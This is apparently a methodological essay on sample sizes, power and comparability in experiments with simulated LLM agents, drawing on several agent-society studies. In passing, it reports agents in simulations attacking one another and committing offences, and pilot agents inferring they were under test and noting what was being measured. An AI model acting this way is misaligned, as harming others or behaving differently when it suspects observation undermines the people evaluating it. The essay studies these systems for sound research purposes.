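A simulation study can have many agents but few independent observations. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MICROVERSE*, put 25 agents with different personas on a grid where water was scarce. The agents could trade, talk, attack each other and revise a written description of their own values. The researchers tested three levels of water consumption with three runs each, which produced 225 agent histories. They describe these as repeated observations of the same 25 personas, "not 225 independent draws from a population". For a claim about water consumption, each condition has three independent observations, one from each run. A claim about ruthless personas in general depends on the seven ruthless characters the researchers wrote, and more runs would not increase that number.

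In a second experiment in the same study, Ng and colleagues varied how readily an agent reconsidered its values, with one run per setting, and 12, 17 and 10 of the 25 agents survived. A chi-squared test that treats each agent as an independent observation gives a p-value of 0.047 for 17 against 10 survivors (calculated for this report), which many researchers would call significant. But the agents competed for the same water, and each setting had only one run, so the test cannot separate the effect of the setting from chance differences between runs. Ng and colleagues report the numbers without such a test.

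*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared five simulated towns of ten agents each over fifteen days. Four towns ran on a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture. All ten agents in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town survived, while all ten in the Grok 4.1 Fast town died within four days. Those ten deaths count as one observation of a collapse, because the agents shared resources and could harm one another.

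Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the overall pattern recurred. If so, the contrast between the towns is not just chance. But they give figures for only one "representative" run per town, so readers cannot tell how much the runs varied. They therefore make no statistical claims about which model is better. In the mixed town, two agents powered by Gemini 3 Flash committed 216 of the 237 recorded offences. A third agent with the same model committed three, so the total reflects the individual histories of those two agents more than the model.

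Some researchers have started to run entire simulated societies more than once. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times and compared the runs with 30 separate periods from a real forum, because nearly all such studies report a single run, according to a review they cite.

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a society of fifty agents ten times from the same starting condition. Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs, and the researchers tracked every pair that made contact, hour by hour. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions when they first met became lasting partners 1.24 times as often as the average pair. To test this difference, the researchers reduced all these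 observations to ten numbers, one for each run, and obtained a p-value of 0.004.

The ten runs used the same fifty personas, so they show what tends to happen with those personas. Some pairs of agents found each other again in several runs, more often than chance and their general sociability would predict. Alisch and colleagues did not find this with any of the other persona sets or models they tried. More runs with the original personas could not have revealed that limit.

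### One agent with edited notes

The memory experiment on the island raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Five test runs included agent 2's note about the rock and five did not. Each run started afresh from a fixed set of files, so the ten runs count as separate observations of how deleting the note affects agent 2.

Cloos and colleagues conclude more broadly that written notes carry the skills agents acquire while playing. For that claim, each agent counts as one observation, and they tested each deletion in only one agent. Running agent 2 another fifty times would make the result for agent 2 more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the other twelve agents behave the same way. Another agent might have recorded the same fact in two places, or build towers in a way that doesn't depend on it.

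Cloos and colleagues could have extended the experiment without new thirty-hour runs. Seven of the thirteen agents had recorded the trick of throwing an object in mid-jump, but the researchers deleted it only from agent 1's files. Deleting it from all seven would have given seven comparisons between an intact and an edited agent, each based on several short runs. The existing evidence comes from a few agents with different notes and different goals. The results are all in the expected direction, which supports the broader claim but doesn't show how often it holds.

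### A hundred replies to one prompt

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question 100 times, each time in a new conversation, and 70 of the replies choose option A. As long as the provider does not change the model in the meantime, these are 100 independent observations of how the model answers that question, because the software draws each reply separately and no reply can influence another. The standard error of the 70% is 4.6 percentage points, and 10,000 replies would reduce it to about 0.5 (the writer's own calculation).

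Repeated replies from one model with one prompt do not count as separate participants, just as a psychologist who asked one person the same question a hundred times would not report a hundred participants. The comparison is imperfect because a person remembers earlier answers and a model in a new conversation does not. But the replies still contain no information about how another model, or the same model with another prompt, would answer.

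Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research with language models, distinguishes claims about how a model behaves under particular prompts from claims that it simulates people. The two kinds of claim concern different populations. For the first, the population is every reply the model could give to the prompt, and a hundred replies are a good sample of it. For the second, the population is people. More replies make the estimate of the model's own percentage more precise, but that percentage may be far from the human one, and the standard error does not measure that difference.

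The same reasoning applies when a researcher gives the model twenty personas and collects five replies from each. All hundred replies help describe these twenty personas, but for a claim about the wider population they represent, the sample size is twenty. The replies also don't test whether a different wording of the question would change the results.

Hurlbert's leaf-bag example illustrates this, since eight bags at one spot are a good sample of that spot. He traces pseudoreplication in such studies to samples that cover a smaller area than the hypothesis does. Twenty years after the original paper, he pointed out that some experiments without replicated treatments still allow a valid test of the treatment's effect. Anyone who alleges pseudoreplication therefore has to name the claim that the data fail to support.

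The Eko study has thirteen observations in one arm and five in the other for the claim that removing SOUL.md and most of the system prompt changes what Opus 4.7 does on this island. To support the broader claim that personas make agents more playful, it has only one model, with and without one persona file, on one island, and another hundred runs of the same two arms would not add more personas, models or islands.

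## How many runs are enough

Thirteen runs with SOUL.md and five without it are enough to detect a very large effect of the instructions, but would usually miss a moderate one. Before paying for any runs, a researcher can calculate how large an effect must be for the planned number of runs to detect it reliably.

### The planning formula

Suppose each arm has n runs, and outcomes have the same standard deviation s in both arms. The average of one arm has variance s²/n, and the difference between the two averages has variance 2s²/n. The square root, s√(2/n), is the standard error of the difference, which measures how far the observed difference typically lies from the true one.

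A two-sided test at the 5% level reports an effect when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences scatter around the true one, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For the test to report a real effect 80% of the time, that point has to sit on the 1.96 line, so the true difference must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If d stands for the true difference measured in standard deviations,

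d × s = 2.80 × s × √(2/n)

The s cancels, and solving for n gives

n per arm = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 80% is the study's power, the chance that it detects an effect of the stated size if the effect is real. Raising the power to 95% increases the 15.7 to 26, which is why Bjarnason and colleagues needed 15 runs instead of 9 to detect an improvement of two percentage points.

For d = 1 the formula gives 16 runs per arm, and for d = 0.5 it gives 63, so halving the effect quadruples the number of runs. A t-test needs one more run per arm in both cases because the researcher has to estimate s from the same runs, which adds uncertainty. For an effect of 0.2 on a related scale for percentages, *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a requirement of 393 per group, the same number as the formula.

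An effect of one standard deviation (d = 1) is large, because a random run with the persona would score higher than a random run without it 76% of the time, compared with 64% for d = 0.5 and 50% for no effect. At about $180 per thirty-hour run, enough runs to detect d = 1 in an island experiment would cost about $6,000, and enough to detect d = 0.5 would cost about $23,000 (the writer's own calculation).

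The formula also works on real data. In the flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095, with a standard deviation of 0.0107. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives a d of about 0.89 and so an n of about 20, the number they report.

When the outcome is more complicated than one number per run, researchers can estimate an experiment's power by simulation. They generate artificial data with a known effect, apply the planned test, and count how often it finds the effect. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) used this method to justify 50 runs per condition. The experiment varied features of the configuration files, such as their size. The agent reads these files as standing instructions, as it would SOUL.md. Fifty runs gave a power of at least 98% for a shift of 15 percentage points in how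 often the agent followed an instruction. For a shift of 10 points, power ranged from 70% for file size to 99% for some other features.

### Thirteen runs against five

When the arms have different sizes, the standard error of the difference is s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). For thirteen and five runs it is 0.53 s, and multiplying by 2.80 gives 1.47 s. The island comparison could therefore detect an effect of about 1.5 standard deviations with 80% power, or just under 1.6 with a t-test. At an effect of 1.5 standard deviations, a random run from the higher arm would score higher than a random run from the lower arm 86% of the time.

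Most of the uncertainty comes from having only five runs without the persona file. If Cloos and colleagues added eight more, for about $1,400, the smallest detectable effect would fall from 1.47 to 1.10. Adding eight runs with the file instead would lower it only to 1.39, and no number of them could lower it below 1.25 (the writer's own calculation).

The appendix reports no clear difference, but the same arithmetic shows that an effect of 0.5 or even 1 standard deviation could easily be present. Even if the two arms had exactly the same average on some outcome, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences compatible with the data, would extend 1.1 standard deviations in each direction.

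*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* reports a similar result, a correlation of −0.16 across six models (p = 0.77). The confidence interval ran from about −0.85 to +0.70, so the paper rightly treats the result as inconclusive rather than as evidence against the suspected relationship.

### Counting the ways to assign the labels

The planning formula assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is doubtful with five runs. The permutation test, which Zheng and colleagues used on their committees, does not assume this. For example, three agents with a persona might take up 12, 14 and 15 activities, and three without one might take up 7, 9 and 10. The averages differ by 5. If the persona had no effect, each agent would have taken up the same number of activities under either label.

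There are 20 ways to choose which three of six agents are labelled "with persona". Only the actual allocation gives a difference of +5, and only its mirror image gives −5, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. A larger difference would not lower it, because 0.10 is the smallest two-sided p-value this test can give with three runs per arm. The exploratory check by Zheng and colleagues also had three runs per arm and produced a p-value of 0.10.

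With four runs per arm, there are 70 ways to allocate the runs between arms, and the minimum p-value is 0.03. With five per arm, there are 252 ways, and the minimum is 0.008. With thirteen runs in one arm and five in the other, there are 8,568 ways, and the p-value can fall to 0.0002 or lower. A lower minimum allows an extreme result to have a smaller p-value, but it does not make a moderate effect easier to detect.

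Cloos and colleagues used a relative of this test, the Mann–Whitney U test, in their memory experiment, with five runs on each side. It compares every run on one side with every run on the other, 25 pairs in all, and counts how often the intact agent did better. Without ties, a p-value below 0.01 requires the same side to win all 25 pairs, and a value below 0.05 allows at most two exceptions (the writer's calculation). Five runs per side were therefore enough in that experiment only because the deletions had very large effects.

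### The tower-building comparison

In the later one-hour tests, the island's twelve cubes were enough for two five-block towers, so an agent that built more must have learned how to make extra cubes. Cloos and colleagues report that eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the thirteen newcomers.

Fisher's exact test is a permutation test for counts of this kind. Ten of the 26 agents succeeded. If experience made no difference, all 5,311,735 possible sets of ten successful agents would be equally likely. At least eight of the ten are experienced in 109,967 of these sets, or 2.07%. An equally lopsided result in favour of the newcomers is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.04 (the writer's own calculation).

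If one of the eight experienced agents had stopped at two towers, the p-value would have been 0.10 instead of 0.04, so a single agent can move the result across the 5% threshold. These two values represent nearly the same strength of evidence, and it would be a mistake to draw opposite conclusions from them. Either way, the result favours experience, and the experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers.

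Exact counts matter for the same reason. On another goal, throwing a block onto the Spire, three experienced agents and "more than half" of the newcomers failed. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.23 if seven newcomers failed, 0.11 if eight did, and 0.05 if nine did (the writer's calculation). Testing more goals also makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance.

With thirteen agents against five, Fisher's test can detect only a very large persona effect on any single activity. Eight of the thirteen agents with SOUL.md reached the top of the Spire, and the p-value would be below 0.05 only if none of the five without the file had done so. If one of the five had succeeded, the p-value would be 0.29, and if all five had, it would be 0.25. For an activity that all thirteen agents recorded, at least three of the five would have to lack it to bring the p-value below 0.05 (the writer's own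 calculation).

### What five runs leave open

None of the five Kimi agents reported laying a pattern on the ground. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, the probability that it is absent from all five is (1 − p)⁵, which is 5% when p is 45%. The behaviour could therefore occur in almost half of all runs with that model. With thirteen runs and no occurrences, the upper bound on p is 21%. A researcher would need 59 runs without an occurrence to lower it to 5%.

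The usual error bars hide this uncertainty. They rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. For a share p̂ observed in n runs, the standard formula gives p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). If a behaviour occurs in none of five runs, the formula gives 0% ± 0, which implies certainty that it never happens. One of the five Codex agents reported building a tower, for which the formula gives a range of −15% to 55%. An exact method based on the binomial distribution gives 0.5% to 72% (the writer's calculation).

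Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that error bars based on the central limit theorem are usually far too small for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. They recommend other frequentist methods and Bayesian ones, and provide a small software library for the Bayesian methods. Their argument is about test questions, but it applies even more strongly to agent experiments, where even a large study has only a few dozen runs. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, ask researchers to use inferential statistics where applicable, and with cohorts this small, the choice of method can change the conclusion.

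A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible value was before the experiment, and updates it with the data. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the tower results imply a 99% probability that experienced agents have a higher success rate than newcomers. The difference between the two rates is probably between 7 and 69 percentage points (the writer's own calculation). These figures are more informative than "p = 0.04" because they show that it is fairly certain experienced agents do better, though the size of their advantage is hardly known.

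The drawback of a Bayesian bound is that it depends heavily on the prior when there are few runs. For the behaviour that none of five agents showed, the flat prior gives a 95% upper bound of 39%. A researcher who expected the behaviour in about a tenth of runs might choose a prior that lowers the bound to 19%. Because both bounds come from the same five runs, anyone reporting such a result should state the prior and give the bound under another reasonable one.

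Small cohorts also give poor estimates of how much outcomes vary. If outcomes roughly follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation can be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value estimated from five runs. Thirteen runs narrow that range to 0.7 to 1.7 times.

A five-run pilot is an unreliable basis for planning because it gives an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, and the required number of runs depends on the square of that value. Suppose a pilot suggests that 16 runs per arm will be enough to detect a difference that matters to the researcher. If the true standard deviation is at the low end of the range consistent with the pilot, 6 runs per arm would be enough, but if it is at the high end, the researcher would need about 130.

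### Why significant results from small studies are too large

In a small study, only a large observed difference will be statistically significant. The table shows this for a two-sided t-test at the 5% level, with effects and differences measured in standard deviations (the writer's own calculation).

| Runs in the two arms | Smallest effect detected with 80% power | Power for a true effect of 0.5 | Smallest observed difference that is significant |
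|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 2.0 | 11% | 1.46 |
| 13 and 5 | 1.6 | 15% | 1.12 |
| 17 and 17 | 1.0 | 29% | 0.70 |
| 30 and 30 | 0.7 | 48% | 0.52 |
| 64 and 64 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.35 |

With five runs per arm and a true effect of 0.5, about one experiment in nine produces a significant result. In each of those experiments the observed difference is at least 1.46, nearly three times the true effect. About 4% of the significant results point in the wrong direction. The test works as intended, since it keeps false positives at 5% when there is no effect. The exaggeration arises because the researcher pays attention only to significant differences.

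If nine laboratories each test a persona with a true effect of 0.5 on five agents per arm, on average one of them will find a significant effect. The effect it publishes will be much larger than the true one, and a later team that plans its study around the published size will choose far too few runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as an established problem and cites a 2020 study by Card and colleagues, which found too little statistical power and exaggerated effects in research on language processing.

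Picking the best of several agents inflates results in a similar way. In another part of their work, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave each agent three runs. They then divided the gap between the best and worst agents' averages by the typical gap between a single agent's best and worst runs. If six agents did not really differ, chance would produce a ratio of about 0.9. The ratio was between 1.0 and 1.3 on four of the six models they tested, so the apparent ranking of the agents reflected little more than luck.

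### More agents or more tests of each agent

A researcher with money for a larger experiment can start more agents or test the existing ones more often. Let B be the variance between units, such as separately started agents, and W the variance between repeated tests of one unit. With n units and m tests of each, the average has the variance

(B + W/m) / n

More tests shrink only the second term, while more units shrink both. This is the design effect in another form.

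*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) provides numbers for both terms. Language models wrote a harness, or scaffold, for playing ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games, and then revised it twice using records of its play on five games. Lehmann and Vahdati scored every version from 0 to 100 on twenty other games. They tested nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three independent attempts each. This produced 27 lineages, each containing an original harness and its two revisions.

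The score rose by an average of 2.8 points between the original and the second revision, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4. Fifteen lineages improved and twelve got worse. The changes had a standard deviation of 11.92 points. Because each lineage is compared with itself, the required number of lineages is 7.85/d², where d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. That is half the number needed per arm when comparing separate groups. With 27 lineages, the experiment could reliably detect only an average change of at least 6.4 to 6.7 points. Detecting a change of 5 points would require 47 lineages, and 3 points would require 126.

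Some of the spread came from luck during play. When Lehmann and Vahdati evaluated one finished harness ten times, its score ranged from 43 to 55, with a standard deviation of 3.99. A change is the difference between two evaluations, so W, the variance due to this luck, is 2 × 3.99², or about 32. The total variance is 11.92², or about 142, which leaves about 110 for B, the remaining variance (the writer's calculation). Repeating every evaluation without limit would lower the smallest detectable change only from 6.7 to 5.9 points.

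For about $28,000, the researchers could evaluate the first and last harness of every lineage three more times, which would lower the detectable change to about 6.1 points. The same money would pay for about 42 new lineages at $671 each and lower the detectable change to about 4.1 points (the writer's calculation from their costs).

Repeated evaluations help show whether a measured change is real. Three lineages with the same model and the same starting condition had changed by +33, −15 and −11 points. Lehmann and Vahdati evaluated the first two again, with three fresh pairs of evaluations each, and found average changes of +31 and −17 points. The large gain and the large loss were therefore real properties of those two harnesses, but they are still only two observations of what revision does.

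This conclusion depends on how much of the variance is due to chance. The standard deviation of 3.99 for repeated evaluations comes from a single harness that the researchers picked after seeing the results. If it were 8, unlimited repeats would lower the detectable change to 2.1 points, and repeats would be well worth running. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites such a case from Miller (2024) and credits additional responses with lowering the smallest detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. For such a drop, chance differences between responses to the same question must have made up at least two thirds of the variance (the writer's own calculation).

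A standard result combines these variances with the costs. If starting a unit costs C and each test costs c, the best number of tests per unit is

m = √((C/c) × (W/B))

For the harness study, the best number of evaluations per lineage comes to about 0.5, so a single evaluation was the right choice. The island differs because an agent needs thirty hours of experience, at about $180, before a one-hour test that costs about $6. If luck within a test mattered as much as the differences between agents, the best design would test each experienced agent five or six times (the writer's own calculation). Cloos and colleagues tested each agent once per goal in the main comparison.

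The persona comparison itself has no such trade-off. The thirty-hour run is the measurement, and the only way to repeat it is to start another agent.

### Adding runs until the result is clear

Choosing the number of runs in advance guards against false positives. If a researcher instead starts with five runs per arm and adds more until the result is significant at the 5% level, they will sometimes stop at a random peak, because the difference between the arms fluctuates as runs come in. Each additional check increases that risk.

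*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) uses a simulation with a fair coin to show how repeated testing increases false positives. Ten thousand simulated researchers tossed the coin up to 200 times and tested its fairness after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. Each test had a 5% false-positive rate, but 16.5% of the researchers declared the coin unfair at some point. A persona with no effect would look effective about as often if someone tested it five times on a similar schedule.

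Stopping when the money runs out does not invalidate a test, as long as the results so far did not influence the budget. In practice, stopping for lack of money is hard to separate from stopping because of the results. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a method for testing whether models understand price charts, notes that researchers who pay for each model request routinely stop early because they run out of money, the provider withdraws the model, or they have seen interim results. Ordinary tests are invalid when the stopping point depends on the data, so the paper uses an e-process, which remains valid whenever the researcher stops.

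An e-process works like a bet against the claim that there is no effect. Suppose a researcher runs agents in pairs, one with the persona and one without, and records which takes up more activities. The score starts at 1. The researcher multiplies it by 1.4 each time the agent with the persona wins and by 0.6 each time it loses. If there is no effect, wins and losses are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the researcher checks it. A score of 20 therefore justifies reporting an effect at the 5% level.

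This freedom requires more pairs. The score reaches 20 after nine straight wins, whereas a researcher who had committed to exactly five pairs could report the same one-sided result after five straight wins. In the coin simulation, the e-process gave a false alarm in only 3.1% of cases, so it was stricter than necessary.

A researcher who wants to check only once or twice can use a simpler method, a group sequential design, which fixes the number and timing of the checks in advance and makes each one stricter. With two checks, for example, testing each at 2.5% keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) criticises the rigid schedule of such designs. It proposes keeping the planned test and predicting, as data arrive, whether that test will find an effect at the end. The method also covers tests that don't assume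 a particular distribution, which would suit small agent cohorts.

The existing island runs could also serve as a pilot. Cloos and colleagues, or anyone else, could pick the most promising difference between the thirteen and the five, decide in advance how many new runs to do in each arm, and test that difference on the new runs alone. The earlier results can then guide the choice of outcome without biasing the test.

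Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, worry about the opposite problem. When simulations take little compute, a researcher can keep running them until any difference, however trivial, becomes statistically significant. Lofgren and colleagues therefore reject p-values for simulations. The same problem applies in principle to personas, because any additional text changes the model's probabilities at least slightly. An effect of exactly zero is therefore unlikely, and enough runs would eventually detect some difference.

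Lofgren and colleagues propose starting with at least 30 runs, recalculating the variance after each new one, and stopping once it has barely changed for a fixed number of runs. An advantage of this rule is that stopping does not depend on finding a difference between the arms. However, the variance can settle while the standard error is still larger than the difference of interest, so a stable variance does not guarantee a precise comparison. They also divide the variance by the average, which makes the result depend on the unit of measurement. Recording an activity in minutes instead of hours makes the number sixty times larger, so the same threshold would require more runs.

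Planning for precision, which means deciding in advance how narrow the confidence interval has to be, avoids both problems. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how winning or losing money would feel, simulating 30 participants per model and condition. To check whether 30 were enough, they used an earlier dataset with 60 participants per model. They repeatedly drew random samples of different sizes from it, with replacement, to see how much the estimates varied at each size.

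Moving from the smaller design to the full one typically reduced the standard error by 0.5% of the estimated value, and by less than 5% in 94% of cases. Marks and Vollberg therefore judged the gain too small to justify more participants. They acknowledge that the earlier dataset used slightly different prompts and that they did not test whether the variation carried over.

On the island, it would take about 32 runs per arm, costing about $11,500 in total, to get an interval that extends half a standard deviation in each direction (the writer's own calculation). If the two averages were then equal, the researcher could rule out any effect of the instructions larger than half a standard deviation.

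## Whether two cohorts are comparable

More runs reduce the influence of chance, but they don't remove a difference that existed between the arms from the start. If every run with a persona used one version of a model and every run without it used the next version, a thousand runs per arm would only give a precise estimate of the combined effect of the persona and the version change.

Two cohorts are comparable if the researcher could have swapped any two runs between the arms before they started by changing only the text under study. Both arms therefore need the same model, agent software, tools, run length and world, and the choice of arm must not influence when or where a run takes place.

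### Random assignment of identical copies

In a medical trial, random assignment spreads older and sicker patients across both arms, along with differences nobody measured. Copies of an agent are identical, so only the conditions of their runs differ: start time, machine, the model build the provider is serving, and place in the queue. The researcher therefore has to use random assignment to spread these conditions across the arms.

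Starting times matter on the island even if the provider changes nothing. Cloos and colleagues measured run length in clock hours, and the simulation runs in real time, so an agent on a slow server takes fewer actions in its thirty hours. The agents can also read the clock. Agent 10 laid out twelve blocks as a clock face and, at 16:00 UTC, stood at four o'clock as the hour hand.

In Appendix C.4, Cloos and colleagues call the five agents without SOUL.md a rerun. This suggests that these agents started after the other thirteen, but the appendix gives no dates.

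Shuffling the labels over eighteen slots would almost never put all five runs without the file at the end, since that is one of 8,568 possible orders, but 29% of shuffles would put at least four of them in the same half of the schedule (the writer's own calculation). To prevent this, the researcher can interleave the runs by dividing the schedule into five periods of three or four runs and drawing by lot which run in each period goes without the file. A change between two periods then affects both arms about equally. The permutation test must also reshuffle labels only within periods, to match how they were assigned. That leaves 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 576 arrangements, enough to allow a p-value far below 0.05.

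Clinical researchers call a control group concurrent when it comes from the same period as the treated group. The eight extra runs without SOUL.md considered earlier would not be concurrent, because they would start well after the original thirteen. Five new runs with the file could serve as a check, but with so few runs they would reveal a shift since the first cohort only if it were at least about 1.5 standard deviations. The small number of runs also limits the original comparison to detecting very large effects. It is safer to start new runs in both arms and compare them with each other.

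Adding pilot runs to a small arm can also make it incomparable with an arm that has none. In pilot runs that Cloos and colleagues did before isolating the agents, some agents inferred from the surrounding folders that they were subjects of an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing.

### When the software changes with the model

When Cloos and colleagues replaced Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6, they also replaced Claude Code with Codex or Kimi Code. Each program kept its own default tools, settings and system prompt, and the researchers added the same text about Eko to all three. The measured difference between two of these cohorts therefore combines the effect of the model, the effect of the program and any interaction between them.

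The agents running GPT-5.5 in Codex spent more of their time resting and editing their own files than the agents in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 may be less inclined to play, or Codex's default instructions may encourage the model to finish a job and stop. The appendix heading names both the language model and the coding agent, but Cloos and colleagues cite the result in their discussion as evidence that the inclination to play varies between models. Their comparison of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku supports that claim better, since all three are Anthropic models and presumably ran in Claude Code.

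Running each model in each program would separate the two effects. Bjarnason and colleagues did this when they combined three models with two scaffolds. On the island, two models and two programs would make four combinations, and five runs of each would cost about $3,600 at the rate estimated earlier. The researcher could use all twenty runs for both comparisons, with ten runs for each model and ten for each program (the writer's own calculation). But the design requires programs that accept another company's model.

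The persona comparison mostly meets this standard. Both arms had the same model, program, world and run length, but it is still unclear when they ran.

### Ten hours against thirty

The playfulness scores add up the ratings of all the playful episodes in a run, so a longer run has more time to accumulate points. Cloos and colleagues therefore cut the thirty-hour Opus runs to ten hours, the length of the Sonnet and Haiku runs, before scoring them. At equal length, Opus scored about five times as high as Haiku on each of the four signs of play.

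Truncating the longer runs works here because the instructions don't tell the agents how long a run will last, so the first ten hours of a thirty-hour run are no different from a complete ten-hour run. If the agents had known their deadline, those in the shorter runs might have hurried more or said more goodbyes, and truncation would not have made the two sets of runs equivalent.

Dividing each total by the number of hours would not be an adequate substitute. Suppose an agent takes up eight activities in its first ten hours and four more in the next twenty. Its rate is 0.8 per hour after ten hours and 0.4 after thirty, so the same agent would look half as inventive in the longer run. The graph of activities avoids this problem by showing how the count grows over time, so readers can compare all the cohorts at the tenth hour.

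Truncating the runs at ten hours excludes later events, such as Agent 2's first tower of ten blocks, which it built in its fifteenth hour. The comparison therefore cannot show whether Sonnet or Haiku would have caught up.

### Two model names in one comparison

The model can also change unintentionally between arms. Zheng and colleagues compared committees whose agents talked to each other with committees whose agents did not, then repeated the comparison on five more models, with three runs per arm in each scenario. For DeepSeek-V3, the configuration files contain the name "deepseek-chat" for the runs with conversation and "deepseek-v4-flash" for the runs without it. Nobody recorded the exact version behind either name. Zheng and colleagues disclose this and do not treat the two arms as a verified comparison of the same model.

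The measured effect of conversation was small, at +0.292 in one scenario and −0.042 in the other. A difference between model versions could have produced this effect or hidden a larger one. In the Greenfield scenario, agents that did not talk changed their questionnaire answers by 0.39 points with GPT-4.1-mini and by 1.55 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That 1.16-point gap is larger than the 0.917 points that conversation added in the main experiment, though two versions from the same company probably differ less.

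One of the paper's conclusions depends on this cell. Averaged over the two scenarios, the effect was positive for all five models, which gives a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or 0.031. Without DeepSeek-V3, four positive effects out of four give 1/16, or 0.063 (the writer's calculation).

Zheng and colleagues later ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the same name in both arms, using eight runs in one arm and five in the other for each scenario. The effect was +1.645 in Greenfield and +1.289 in Riverton (p = 0.0008 in both). These runs are much stronger evidence, but they concern a different model and do not correct the flaw in the earlier comparison. The provider also served this model under a rolling name, which it can attach to a new version at any time. Interleaving runs from the two arms would limit the effect of such a change on the comparison.

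Zheng and colleagues could check from the source code that the two arms of their older runs had started with matching prompts, but they could not recover all the server settings. Researchers can avoid this problem by logging each run's start time, software version and whatever model identifier the provider returns.

### Failed and repeated runs

Two arms that start out comparable can stop being comparable if the researcher drops some of the runs. Suppose a curious persona makes agents write longer programs, which sometimes crash the software. Excluding the crashed runs would remove the most adventurous agents from one arm only. Before the experiment starts, the researcher should decide which failures justify replacing a run, such as an outage before the agent's first action, and apply the same rule to both arms. The researcher should also report how many runs each arm lost.

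For each planned run on the additional models, Zheng and colleagues used the last complete attempt. They fixed this rule in advance, listed all the complete attempts and kept results that went against the expected effect. Without these safeguards, the rule would be risky, because the researcher decides when to stop making attempts. If someone repeated every below-average run once and kept the second attempt, the arm's average would rise by 0.4 standard deviations even with no real effect (the writer's calculation). In the solo-writing control, Zheng and colleagues stopped two incomplete attempts for operational reasons, then restarted all ten runs under a revised server schedule, so the whole arm was treated alike.

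Cloos and colleagues published timelines that mark the provider outages in both arms, so anyone can check whether one arm lost more time than the other.

### Unequal cohort sizes

Unequal numbers of runs do not bias either arm's average, but they make the comparison less precise. The average of five runs is too high as often as it is too low, just like the average of thirteen, but by larger amounts. The variance of the difference between the arms is s²(1/13 + 1/5), and setting this equal to 2s²/n, the variance with n runs in each arm, gives n = 7.2. The eighteen runs are worth about seven per arm, whereas an even split would have provided nine (the writer's own calculation). The uneven split was not necessarily a bad choice, since the thirteen runs were needed for the rest of the paper.

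Unequal sizes also make an ordinary t-test more sensitive to its assumption that both arms have the same spread. If the outcomes of the five agents had twice the spread of those of the thirteen, the test would give a false positive about 15% of the time instead of 5%. With nine runs per arm, the rate would stay close to 5% (the writer's own calculation). Welch's t-test largely avoids the problem by estimating each arm's spread separately. A permutation test on the difference in averages still has the problem, because it treats all the runs as interchangeable.

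A count of the distinct behaviours seen anywhere in a cohort is different, because it is biased in favour of the larger cohort. If each run has a 15% chance of showing some behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.85¹³ = 88% in thirteen runs

1 − 0.85⁵ = 56% in five runs

With twenty such behaviours, a researcher would expect to find about 18 in the larger cohort and 11 in the smaller one, even if the agents were identical. The persona would appear to have added seven behaviours. Comparing the best result from each cohort introduces the same bias. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the best of thirteen runs is on average 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five only 1.2 (the writer's own calculations).

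Ecologists face this problem when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes, and their remedy is rarefaction. Applied to agents, it means drawing five of the thirteen at random, counting the distinct behaviours among them, and averaging over all 1,287 possible draws. The researcher then compares this average with the count in the five-run cohort. Nobody has to carry out the draws, because the chance that a behaviour shown by k of N agents appears in a random group of n is

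1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding up this chance over all behaviours gives the rarefied count. The table shows its value for thirteen agents and groups of five (the writer's own calculation).

| Agents showing the behaviour, out of 13 | Chance that it appears among 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 8 | 99.9% |

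Four of the thirteen agents built a tower of at least ten blocks, so that activity adds 0.90 to the rarefied count instead of 1. Behaviours that only one or two agents showed create most of the bias, and rarefaction reduces their contribution the most. It removes the larger cohort's advantage, but the smaller cohort's count still comes from only five agents and could easily have been a few higher or lower.

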